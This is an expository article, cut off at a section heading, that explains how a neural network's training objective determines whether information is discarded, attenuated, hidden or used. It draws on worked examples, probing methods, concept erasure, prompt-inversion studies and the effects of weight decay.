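# How the training objective decides which information a network discards or hides

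## What it means for a network to discard or hide information

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Engineers choose a numerical goal, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the program until its outputs score well against that goal. The inputs nearly always contain more information than the goal requires. For example, a photograph of a road sign also records the weather, the time of day and the quality of the camera.

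A network trained to name the shape in a picture might output "square" for both a red square and a blue square, so its answer does not depend on colour. This could happen in two ways. The network may lose the colour somewhere between the picture and the answer, so that its internal numbers are the same for both squares. Or those numbers may still differ, but the last step of the calculation does not use the difference.

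Somebody who sees only a network's answers cannot tell whether it has discarded information or merely ignores it. If a network ignores colour but still retains it, an engineer who wants to sort pictures by colour can keep the network and replace its last step, but would have to retrain much more if colour were gone. When the ignored information is a patient's identity or instructions for making a poison, someone could recover it and misuse it.

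### Layers, losses and three ways to train

A network does its calculations in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a fixed simple function. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, write the step as

h_k = σ(W_k h_{k−1} + b_k)

where h_{k−1} is the incoming list, W_k the table of weights, b_k a list of adjustable constants, σ the fixed function and h_k the outgoing list. The numbers in h_k are the layer's activations, and the whole list is the layer's *representation* of the input. Everything after that layer, up to the output, is the *readout*. Some philosophers keep the word "representation" for internal states that a system actually uses, as Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) explain in *Use and usability*. Machine learning researchers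 mostly apply it to any internal state that carries information about the input, used or unused, and that looser sense is the one needed here.

The *loss* measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training examples. For naming tasks, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. The *gradient* lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times on small random batches of examples. The *training objective* is the quantity that training decreases or, in some cases, increases.

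*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, states that training stops once the error has fallen far enough. This stopping rule does not depend on what else the representation contains.

Training methods differ in where the feedback comes from:

- In supervised learning, each example comes with a correct answer, usually from a person, such as a picture with the label "square". The loss measures how far the network's output is from that label.
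- In self-supervised learning, the correct answer comes out of the data itself: cover up the next word of a sentence, for instance, and train the network to predict it. Nobody has to label anything, so the training set can be enormous.
- In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions, such as moves in a game, and a score called the reward follows. Training adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over time.

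The feedback in these methods also determines which information a network doesn't need. Colour is useless for naming shapes, but a network needs it to fill in a missing patch of a picture. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that the methods have more in common than their names suggest, and differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce the feedback. That may well be right about the learning mechanism, but the methods can still differ in which information they make unnecessary.

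### One small network, three fates for colour

Suppose the last representation before the output has two numbers. The first is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. The second is +1 for red and −1 for blue. A red square is (1, 1) and a blue square is (1, −1). Half of the squares and half of the circles are red.

The readout has weights (1, 0), so it computes 1 × shape + 0 × colour and outputs 1 for both squares. But a second readout with weights (0, 1) would recover the colour exactly.

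If we shrink the colour number to a hundredth of its size, the squares become (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), and the output is still 1. A second readout with weights (0, 100) can still recover colour perfectly if the numbers are exact. But if we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number, the best possible guess at colour is right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Shape is as easy to read as before.

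Finally, set the colour number to 0. Both squares are now (1, 0), and no readout of any kind can separate them.

| Colour number | Output for either square | Colour recovered, exact numbers | Colour recovered, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 1 | 100% | practically 100% |
| ±0.01 | 1 | 100% | about 54% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% (chance) | 50% (chance) |

The output column is the same all the way down. Telling the rows apart takes a vocabulary that covers the inside of the network as well as its answers:

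- Information is **discarded** when no method in a stated class of tests can recover it from the network.
- It is **attenuated** when it is still recoverable, but so weak that small noise or a simple decoder loses it.
- It is **hidden** when it is recoverable from the representation or the weights, although the output no longer depends on it.
- It is **used** when changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the output.

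The last definition follows Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*. A classifier uses a property M if setting M to one value rather than another changes the distribution of its outputs. They also prove that a property can be perfectly readable and unused. Their construction is nearly the same as the one above, with a representation (M, Z) in which M and Z are independent and a classifier that outputs only the sign of Z.

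"Attenuated" describes how strong information is and "hidden" describes whether it is used, so information can be both. Colour at ±0.01 is both when the readout weights are (1, 0). With readout weights (1, 100), it would be attenuated but fully used, since the readout would multiply it back up to ±1.

Whether a network appears to use a piece of information also depends on which output one examines. With readout weights of (1, 0.3) on the original representation, a red square scores 1.3 and a blue one 0.7. If the network labels anything that scores above zero a square, both get the same label, so colour looks ignored to anyone who checks only the label, even though it changes the score.

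Attenuation also occurs in real networks. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) examined speech models given further training for a particular task. In the top layers of a model tuned to identify speakers, a decoder could still recover phonetic information (which speech sounds occurred) with non-trivial accuracy. But phonetic features contributed almost nothing when the study tried the reverse, reconstructing a layer's activations from known features of the speech. Much the same was true of the speaker's identity in a model tuned to transcribe speech. The two-number example shows the same pattern. At ±0.01, colour accounts for only about 0.01% of the representation's variance, but an exact decoder can still recover it.

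### Mutual information and what later layers cannot regain

The standard measure of how much one thing tells about another is *mutual information*. It rests on entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between a property Y and a representation Z is the drop in uncertainty about Y that comes from seeing Z:

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

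Colour in the example is equally likely to take either of two values, so H is 1 bit. At full strength, seeing the representation removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. At ±0.01 with exact numbers it is still 1 bit, because mutual information does not depend on scale. Adding the noise at that scale reduces it to about 0.007 bits, and setting the colour number to 0 reduces it to zero.

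Mutual information also gives "irrelevant" a strict meaning. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) defines a nuisance as something that affects the input but has zero mutual information with the answer. Colour is a nuisance here only because squares and circles are red equally often. If 90% of squares were red and 90% of circles were blue, deleting the colour number would still leave about 0.53 bits of colour information in the shape number, and a decoder could guess colour from shape alone with 90% accuracy. A network could not remove this information and still name shapes correctly.

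A representation can contain information about a property even when the property itself can't be recovered from it. Su and Zhang give the example of a representation that contains only the square of a number M, where M is as likely to be negative as positive. The representation preserves the size of M but not its sign, so the best estimate of M, judged by squared error, is no better than always answering zero.

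What happens to information on its way through the layers is subject to a theorem called the *data processing inequality*: no calculation on Z, however clever, can increase the information that Z carries about Y. Tishby and Zaslavsky apply it to networks. If each layer reads only from the layer before it, then for an earlier layer h_j and a later layer h_i,

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;h_j) ≥ I(Y;h_i) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ)

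where X is the input and Ŷ the network's output. Whatever one layer loses about Y, the later layers cannot get back. A layer that multiplies colour by 0.01 has done nothing irreversible, provided the numbers are exact, since the next layer can multiply it by 100. A layer that multiplies colour by 0 has ended the matter.

The chain of inequalities is guaranteed only when each layer reads solely from the one before, and some networks break this condition. Their skip connections carry data from an early layer straight to a much later one. *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021) points out that the chain can fail in such a network, and reports experiments in which it does. Colour could be missing from a middle layer but present in a later one, because a skip connection carried it past the middle layer. Residual connections, in which a layer adds its result to its own input, are a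 milder case. The chain still holds for them if the state is measured after the addition, as in *Skip-It?* (2025).

The theorem also counts information as present however much computation it takes to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as its plain text but is useless to a reader with ordinary abilities. Decrypting the message adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it greatly increases how much the reader can use. Later layers of a network can likewise make a property easier to extract than it was in earlier layers.

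The definition of "discarded" has to mention a class of tests because a network's internal state can identify its input exactly. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They proved that in the standard text-generating kind, two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last position of the text, both before training and after any finite amount of it. Two prompts can share a state only if the weights take on exceptional values, which random starting weights and gradient steps have zero probability of producing. The researchers found no shared states in billions of comparisons on six language models. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the activations. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens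 (words or pieces of words) until one reproduces the state at that position.

At face value, this means that such a model discards nothing about its prompt, but the guarantee is weak for most purposes. The paper's experiments count two states as different if they are more than a millionth apart, so the faint colour at ±0.01 would pass easily. The algorithm also needs the states at every position, and the paper leaves efficient recovery from the final state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up, describes the difficulty as computational, because there is one right answer and the problem is finding it efficiently. The word "discarded" would almost never apply to a language model's prompt unless it came with a test that somebody can check, such as whether any linear decoder can recover the information.

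### Activations and weights

So far "information" has meant facts about the current input, such as that a square is red. Those facts are in the activations, which change with each input. A network also contains information learned from its training data. That information is in the weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. Achille and colleagues describe the weights as a representation of past data and the activations as representations of data the network has not seen before.

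Information can be present in a network's activations but not in its weights, or the reverse. If a prompt contains a made-up telephone number, a language model's activations will carry the number even though the weights never did. If the weights store a recipe for a poison and the prompt is about pruning roses, a search through the activations may find no trace of the recipe, but a different prompt could still bring it out. A test on activations therefore covers only the inputs tried. It doesn't necessarily show what the weights contain, which is what matters for unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model.

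Achille and colleagues mathematically link the information in a network's weights to the information in its activations. They measure the information in the weights by how much one can disturb them before performance suffers, so a weight that tolerates any disturbance stores nothing about the task. They show that a network with little information in its weights must also have little *effective* information in its activations, meaning information that survives such disturbances. Low information in the weights thus forces the network towards invariance, so that it gives the same result when an irrelevant property changes. But effective information covers only what the network uses for its task. Other information may remain in the activations because, they write, "nothing obliges the network to destroy it". They note that networks trained only to classify images often keep enough information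 in their last layer for someone to reconstruct the original picture.

Whether training removes information the task doesn't need, even when the objective doesn't require it, is an empirical question, and for years the evidence was mixed. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) asked whether such information is "suppressed, or just ignored", and cited work on both sides. Some theoretical work held that networks compress away irrelevant information as they learn, but other researchers disputed how general this was. Several studies had decoded properties such as an object's position from networks trained only to identify the object. However, networks that learn a new task often get much worse at an old one, which suggests that training does damage some features.

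Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a property can be decodable from a network and play no part in what the network does. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, which trained networks to name shape, texture or colour, the features that a task did not need were harder to decode than in an untrained network, but could still be decoded more accurately than chance. The comparison with an untrained network is important because random weights already preserve a good deal of information about colour and shape.

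## How to test whether information is gone

Researchers usually test whether a layer of a network still contains information about a property, such as the colour of a shape or the tense of a sentence, by training a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts the property from the layer's activations. They freeze the network's weights, run many inputs through it, and record the layer's activations for each input, along with a label for the property. They train the probe on some of these examples and test it on the rest. Its accuracy on the test examples measures how well it can decode the property from that layer.

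### Linear and nonlinear probes

The simplest probe is linear. It computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the representation, W and b are numbers that the probe learns, and g turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Suppose it does much better on new examples than someone who always guesses the commonest answer. Then the layer carries information about the property, and weighted sums are enough to extract it. The next layer also starts with weighted sums, so it could use the property too.

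A failed linear probe does not prove that information is gone. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of whether models have seen test questions in training, calls such a result "weak evidence of absence" because it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network. For example, suppose a network stores red as +2 for half of the red pictures and −2 for the other half, and blue as 0. The averages for red and blue are both 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way gives every picture a 50% chance of being red, but a probe that can square the number gets every picture right.

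A nonlinear probe has one or more extra layers, so it can find arrangements that a linear probe misses. Such arrangements occur in practice. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. A nonlinear probe's failure is better evidence that the information is gone than a linear probe's, but a larger probe or one trained on more data might still find it.

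A probe's success is harder to interpret, because if a representation identifies its input, a large enough probe could work out the input and then compute the property from scratch. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a positive result from an arbitrarily powerful probe may come from the probe's own power. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the network has learned to represent. It matters less for privacy or safety, since an attacker can still get the information by using a large decoder.

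### What to compare a probe's accuracy with

An untrained network is the usual baseline, because random weights already preserve much of the input. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, ran this comparison on ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word in context as a list of numbers. They randomised every weight above the word-embedding layer, which looks up a fixed list of numbers for each word. A probe for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) was right 97.8% of the time on the first layer of the trained model and 95.7% on that of the randomised one. Training the layers above the embedding added only about two percentage points to the probe's accuracy.

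Another control replaces the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the accuracy on real labels and on random ones the probe's *selectivity*. On ELMo's first layer they found:

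| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly anything. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

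*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of these control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same label everywhere. The best model for the task therefore just memorises each word's label, and the task may be trivial in a way that real language isn't. The objection seems fair, and the remedy is to fit the control to whatever shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an internal state, copied from a chain of written reasoning, will help a model reach the right answer. States from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. As a control, the study shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main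 probes beat this control.

Voita and Titov propose to measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine that Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block with no help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

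L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in the next block | their representations)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K the number of possible labels, and pᵢ the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the property is easy to decode, the probe learns it from few examples and the total, called the *description length*, is short.

Description length distinguishes cases that accuracy confuses. In ELMo's embedding layer, the real labels took 173 kilobits to send and random labels took 302, even though a probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes random labels better than grammar. Description length also showed a wider gap than accuracy did between the trained and randomised versions of ELMo, at 192 and 294 kilobits. Across ten probe designs for the embedding layer, accuracy favoured the random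 labels in eight and description length in none.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues' theory of *usable information* makes the decoder part of the definition. Let V be the set of decoders that somebody is able or willing to use. Each decoder f takes a representation z and assigns a probability to every possible value y of the property. The uncertainty that remains after using the best decoder in the set is

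H_V(Y|Z) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[z](y) over all f in V

and the usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty compared with the best guess that ignores the representation:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z)

where ∅ means that the decoder sees nothing. Xu and colleagues require that every decoder set includes the option of ignoring the representation, so the result can't be negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

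In the example with red at ±2 and blue at 0, the usable information about colour is zero bits for linear decoders and one bit for decoders that can square. The definition also covers attenuated information. Suppose that red is +0.01 and blue is −0.01, and that the decoder multiplies this number by a weight to get a score s, then turns s into a probability of red with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The usable information is about 0.07 bits if the weight can't exceed 10, and practically one bit if it can go up to 1,000.

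V-information is also easier to measure than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers. That difficulty has contributed to a dispute over whether networks compress their inputs during training. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating V-information. The bound shrinks as the sample grows and is looser for more complex sets of decoders.

### Adding noise and rebuilding the input

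Adding random noise to the representation before passing it to the probe tests whether information is robust as well as present. If the probe still succeeds, the information doesn't depend on the last few decimal places of the representation. If the probe succeeds only without noise, the information is attenuated.

Whether a decoder fails under noise also depends on how many noisy copies it gets. In the earlier example, with colour at ±0.01 and noise of 0.1, a decoder with one copy does barely better than chance. With 1,000 copies, each with independent noise, it can average them and be right more than 99.9% of the time.

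Whether information seems to be gone also depends on what the decoder knows about the noise. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) added noise to the internal states of Mistral-7B, an open language model with about seven billion weights, and let an attacker search 500 candidate texts for the one whose state lay closest. Noise concentrated in specially chosen directions cut the attacker's success to 7%, while other noise that did the same harm to the model's predictions left it at 93–95%. But when the attacker knew which directions were noisy and gave them less weight, success rose to 100%. None of the 1,536 noise settings Bell tried kept the state both moderately useful and moderately private against an attacker who adapted to the noise.

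A reconstruction test asks for the whole input instead of one property, so nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, applied one to nine image classifiers. For each layer, they trained a linear decoder to rebuild small patches of that layer's input from its output, and measured success as

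R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the input)

A perfect reconstruction has an R² of 1, and a decoder that always outputs the average patch has an R² of 0. In seven of the nine networks, R² fell from about 1.0 at the first layer that combines neighbouring positions to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last such layer. In the other two, it ended at 0.66 and 0.79.

To find out where the losses came from, Spiridonov and colleagues compared pretrained layers with the same layers given random weights and with layers trained specifically to preserve their input. The layers trained for preservation nearly always scored highest, so the narrowness of the layers didn't cause all of the loss. Pretrained layers scored above random ones in some networks and below them in others. Larger decoders recovered more from layers with a real bottleneck, so the researchers treat their scores as lower bounds.

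A reconstruction can have a high R² and still lack a small but important property. If shape is ±1 and colour is ±0.01, a reconstruction that gets shape exactly right and ignores colour has an R² of 0.9999. A blurred picture, on the other hand, can have a low R² and may still show whose face it is. Probing directly for a particular property is a better test of whether it has been lost.

### Decodable does not mean used

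Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the answer. A probe could still tell past from present in the network's representations of new sentences 82.8% of the time, where chance was 50%. For a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data, the figure was 82.9%.

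Much of this information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When one network started with random embeddings instead, a probe's accuracy at identifying tense on the ordinary data fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But Ravichander and colleagues found that networks still encoded properties the task didn't need without pretrained embeddings, and that networks even encoded properties distributed through the data as random noise. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that the training task needed the information, or even that the network learned it from this task.

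Testing whether a network uses a property requires changing that property inside the network and observing the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions in the representation that the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common answer by more than one percentage point. Then they passed the altered representation to BERT's readout and checked how often it still predicted the right word.

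Any deletion could do some damage, so the researchers also deleted equal numbers of random directions for comparison. Removing coarse parts of speech cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletions cut it only to 89.7%. BERT's readout evidently depends on parts of speech or on something closely tied to them. A probe could also find the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, but removing this information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance for the task, though six properties are too few to establish how the two relate in general.

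In those tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as BERT's training does, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Random deletions lowered it only to 57.5% and 57.3%. So BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when the word is hidden. A finding that information is unused therefore applies only to the inputs and layer tested.

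Removing a property can also delete information correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by restoring the removed property and retraining the readout. For grammatical dependencies, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had deleted more than intended. Even if removal has no effect, the network may have used the property in an earlier layer. Hu and colleagues also point out that later parts of a network can partly compensate for a deleted component.

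A model may be able to use information that a linear probe cannot detect. In the ±2 example, a linear probe for colour does no better than chance, but a later nonlinear layer could still use colour. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot use the information, which is too strong a claim for linear probes.

### Removing information on purpose

Engineers sometimes want a representation that doesn't encode a certain property, such as the writer's sex in a text classifier. One approach is to train the network against an *adversary*, a second network that tries to predict the property from the representation. The adversary trains as usual, but its gradient reaches the main network with the sign reversed, so the main network changes to make the adversary's predictions worse. When the adversary does no better than chance, the property appears to be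 gone.

A method for removing information should be tested with decoders that played no part in the removal. Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg ran such a test in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained classifiers on social media posts against adversaries that tried to predict attributes of the writers, and the adversaries' accuracy fell to chance. They then froze the classifiers and trained new probes on their representations, and these probes predicted the same attributes well above chance. Each classifier had been trained against only one adversary, which was itself still learning, and a probe can recover more because it can train for as long as it needs on a fixed representation.

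Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) in 2023. Instead of training an adversary, it relies on a proof that linear probes can't learn anything about a property if the average representation is the same for every value of it. A linear probe's average score over all red pictures equals its score for the average red picture, so if the red and blue averages coincide, its average score is the same for both colours. Variation around that average can't reduce the expected loss when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped), as the usual ones are. A probe that gives every picture the same score therefore does at least as well.

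LEACE makes the averages coincide with the smallest possible change to the representation, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation, and W rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P picks out the directions in which the rescaled data correlate with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a property with k values, LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions. Elazar and colleagues' iterative method removed 264 directions for 12 coarse parts of speech, while LEACE would remove at most 11.

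LEACE's guarantee is exact, but it covers only linear probes. If red is ±2 and blue is 0, the averages already coincide and LEACE changes nothing, yet a decoder that squares the number recovers colour perfectly. The network's next layer could do the same and make colour linearly readable. The guarantee also applies to a probe's loss, not its accuracy. A hand-set linear rule that calls everything above 1 red gets 75% of these pictures right. The averages also come from a particular dataset and may differ for other kinds of input.

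### Different prompts, different states

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states in a language model. This is a reason to expect that a strong enough decoder will find some information about the prompt in those states.

The proof takes any two prompts s and s′ and considers the squared distance between their final states as a function of the network's weights θ:

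f(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Every operation in the transformer is *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area. To rule out "zero everywhere", Nikolaou and colleagues describe weights that give the two prompts different states. For instance, if the prompts first differ at an early word, the weights are set so that the attention mechanism, which copies information between positions, copies from that word to the last position.

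Random starting weights almost surely fall outside such a set. Training doesn't move them into it, because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but, with negligible exceptions, can't flatten it. The conclusion holds for all pairs of prompts up to a given length at once, because there are only finitely many such prompts.

The proof assumes exact numbers, but real computers round them. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) notes that the proof also excludes common practices such as clipping large gradients and training at low precision. Finite precision limits how many states a network can have. The final state of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can take 2^65,536 combinations. Each token carries about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states,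 and some prompts must share a state.

Nobody has found two different ordinary prompts that produce the same state at normal precision. When Nikolaou and colleagues compared the states of 100,000 texts, the two closest in the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B were 0.62 apart, far above the threshold of a millionth below which they counted states as the same. For two smaller models, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model without finding a match.

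Rounding the weights to four bits produced no collisions either. When von Strauss rounded the activations instead, there were still no collisions at eight bits, but a small number appeared at four bits, mostly in deeper layers. This makes sense because coarse weights can still produce finely varying activations, whereas rounding the activations can merge neighbouring states directly.

A network almost always keeps some information about the prompt, whatever its training objective, so a useful test specifies a decoder, a noise level and a budget. For example, one could test whether a linear probe trained on 10,000 examples can identify a writer's sex from a given layer's activations after rounding them to eight bits.

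### What recovery costs

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, shows how little computation it can take to recover a prompt from one layer's states and the model's weights. On GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying candidate tokens in random order took over an hour per prompt. SIPIT is faster because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try next. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to four bits, it recovered ten-token prompts perfectly in about nine minutes each, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. The method also tolerates noise, as long as the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

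*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* tested a different search on GPT-2. The search adjusts an artificial word embedding until it reproduces the observed state, then looks for the nearest real token. With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling the steps and allowing 10,000 candidates raised recovery to 97.5% and the time per token from 15 to 28 seconds. Most of the failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token. Someone who had tried only the slower method with the lower limits might have concluded that a third of the prompts could not be recovered.

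A decoder that works well on clean states can fail on noisy ones. Bell trained a model that recovered 94% of GPT-2 text openings exactly from clean states. It recovered none after Bell added noise scaled to how sensitive the output was to each number in the state. The noise also made the states much less useful.

Finding knowledge that sits only in the weights takes other methods, such as briefly retraining a model after unlearning. For activations, the tests permit these conclusions:

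| Test | If it succeeds | If it fails | Control to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The property is present and easy to extract | The property is not linearly decodable at this layer, but may still be present | Untrained network, random labels |
| Nonlinear probe | The property is recoverable, though the probe may do much of the work | No decoder of this size, with this much data, finds it | Random labels, description length |
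| Probe under added noise | The property is robust at this noise level | The property is attenuated if a probe succeeds without noise | A decoder that knows the noise, repeated copies |
| Reconstruction of the input | Much of the input is recoverable, though a small property may be missing | This decoder and budget are not enough | Untrained layer, larger decoder, longer search |
| Causal removal (success means that the output changes) | The network uses the property or something correlated with it | There is no evidence of use at this layer on these inputs | Deletion of random directions, handing the property back |

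## What gradient descent does to a feature the loss does not need

Gradient descent changes a weight only if the change would alter the loss, so it doesn't remove a feature (a property of the input, such as colour, that a layer represents) just because the task doesn't need it. An unneeded feature that never affects the outputs can stay in the network indefinitely. If the feature does affect them, it usually adds error, so training either weakens it or changes the readout to ignore it. Weight decay and random noise during training can also weaken a feature.

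### What the gradient reaches

Take a readout with weights w that computes a single output, y = w·h, from the representation h. If the right answer is t and the loss is the squared error (y − t)², the gradient of the loss with respect to h is

2(y − t)w

This gradient always lies along w, and the error sets its size. A component of h perpendicular to w adds nothing to the output, so it gets no gradient. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, prove a matching result for features. They treat h as a sum of vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present in the input, and prove that the average update to every feature's vector lies along w.

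Suppose h has two numbers and the readout weights stay at (1, 0), so the output is simply h₁. The network should output the shape s. As before, s and the colour c are each +1 or −1, independently of each other. Before training,

h₁ = 0.4s + 0.5c

h₂ = 0.3s + 0.8c

The average loss is (0.4 − 1)² + 0.5² = 0.61. Let the learning rate, which multiplies the gradient to give the size of each step, be 0.25. Each step then halves the distance between shape's coefficient in h₁ and its ideal value of 1. It also halves colour's coefficient in h₁. Nothing in h₂ changes.

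| Step | Shape in h₁ | Colour in h₁ | Colour in h₂ | Colour in h₂, with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.800 | 0.792 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.125 | 0.800 | 0.784 |
| 3 | 0.925 | 0.063 | 0.800 | 0.776 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.800 | 0.293 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.800 | 0.005 |

Without weight decay, training hides colour. The output soon stops depending on it, but a probe can still recover it exactly from h₂ − 0.3h₁ = 0.8c.

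Training normally also adjusts the readout, which can turn until it is perpendicular to colour's vector. If the readout in this example trains at the same learning rate, it settles near (1.13, −0.15). About 0.11 of colour then stays even in h₁, because the readout's negative weight on h₂ cancels its effect on the output. The length of colour's vector falls only from 0.94 to 0.82.

When a network has more outputs, a feature has fewer directions it can occupy without affecting them. A representation of 512 numbers has 511 independent directions that don't affect the output if there is one readout, and 502 if there are ten independent readouts. In simulations by Masip and colleagues, features from earlier tasks that were still active but no longer useful deteriorated more when the network had more readouts.

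### Weight decay

Weight decay, a common addition to training, multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. In the last column of the table, that number is 0.99. After 500 steps, weight decay has reduced colour's coefficient in h₂ to 0.005, although the gradient there is always zero. It also shrinks shape's coefficient in h₁, but the gradient of the loss counteracts the decay, and the coefficient settles at 0.98.

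Weight decay can be very slow to weaken a feature. If each step shrinks the weights by one part in 20,000, a feature that gets no gradient takes about 14,000 steps to lose half its strength. It never quite reaches zero, so weight decay does not strictly discard it.

In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) derive the long-run result for a general layer. Once training has settled, the effects of learning, gradient noise and weight decay on the spread of the representation must balance, with noise widening it and weight decay narrowing it. In a direction where the gradient is always zero, only weight decay acts, so the spread must be zero. A layer in this state would contain only directions that matter to the loss. In their experiments with fully connected networks, stronger weight decay always brought layers closer to the predicted state, and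 later layers tended to be closer than earlier ones. They warn that with weak weight decay, reaching this state might take longer than anyone would train a network.

Weight decay can also change how a network encodes a property. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) followed one input property late into training with weight decay. A linear probe's R² for the property fell from 0.98 to 0.86. Others had interpreted this drop as a loss of information, but a probe with one small hidden layer still reached 0.99 on the same representations.

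### When an unneeded feature adds error

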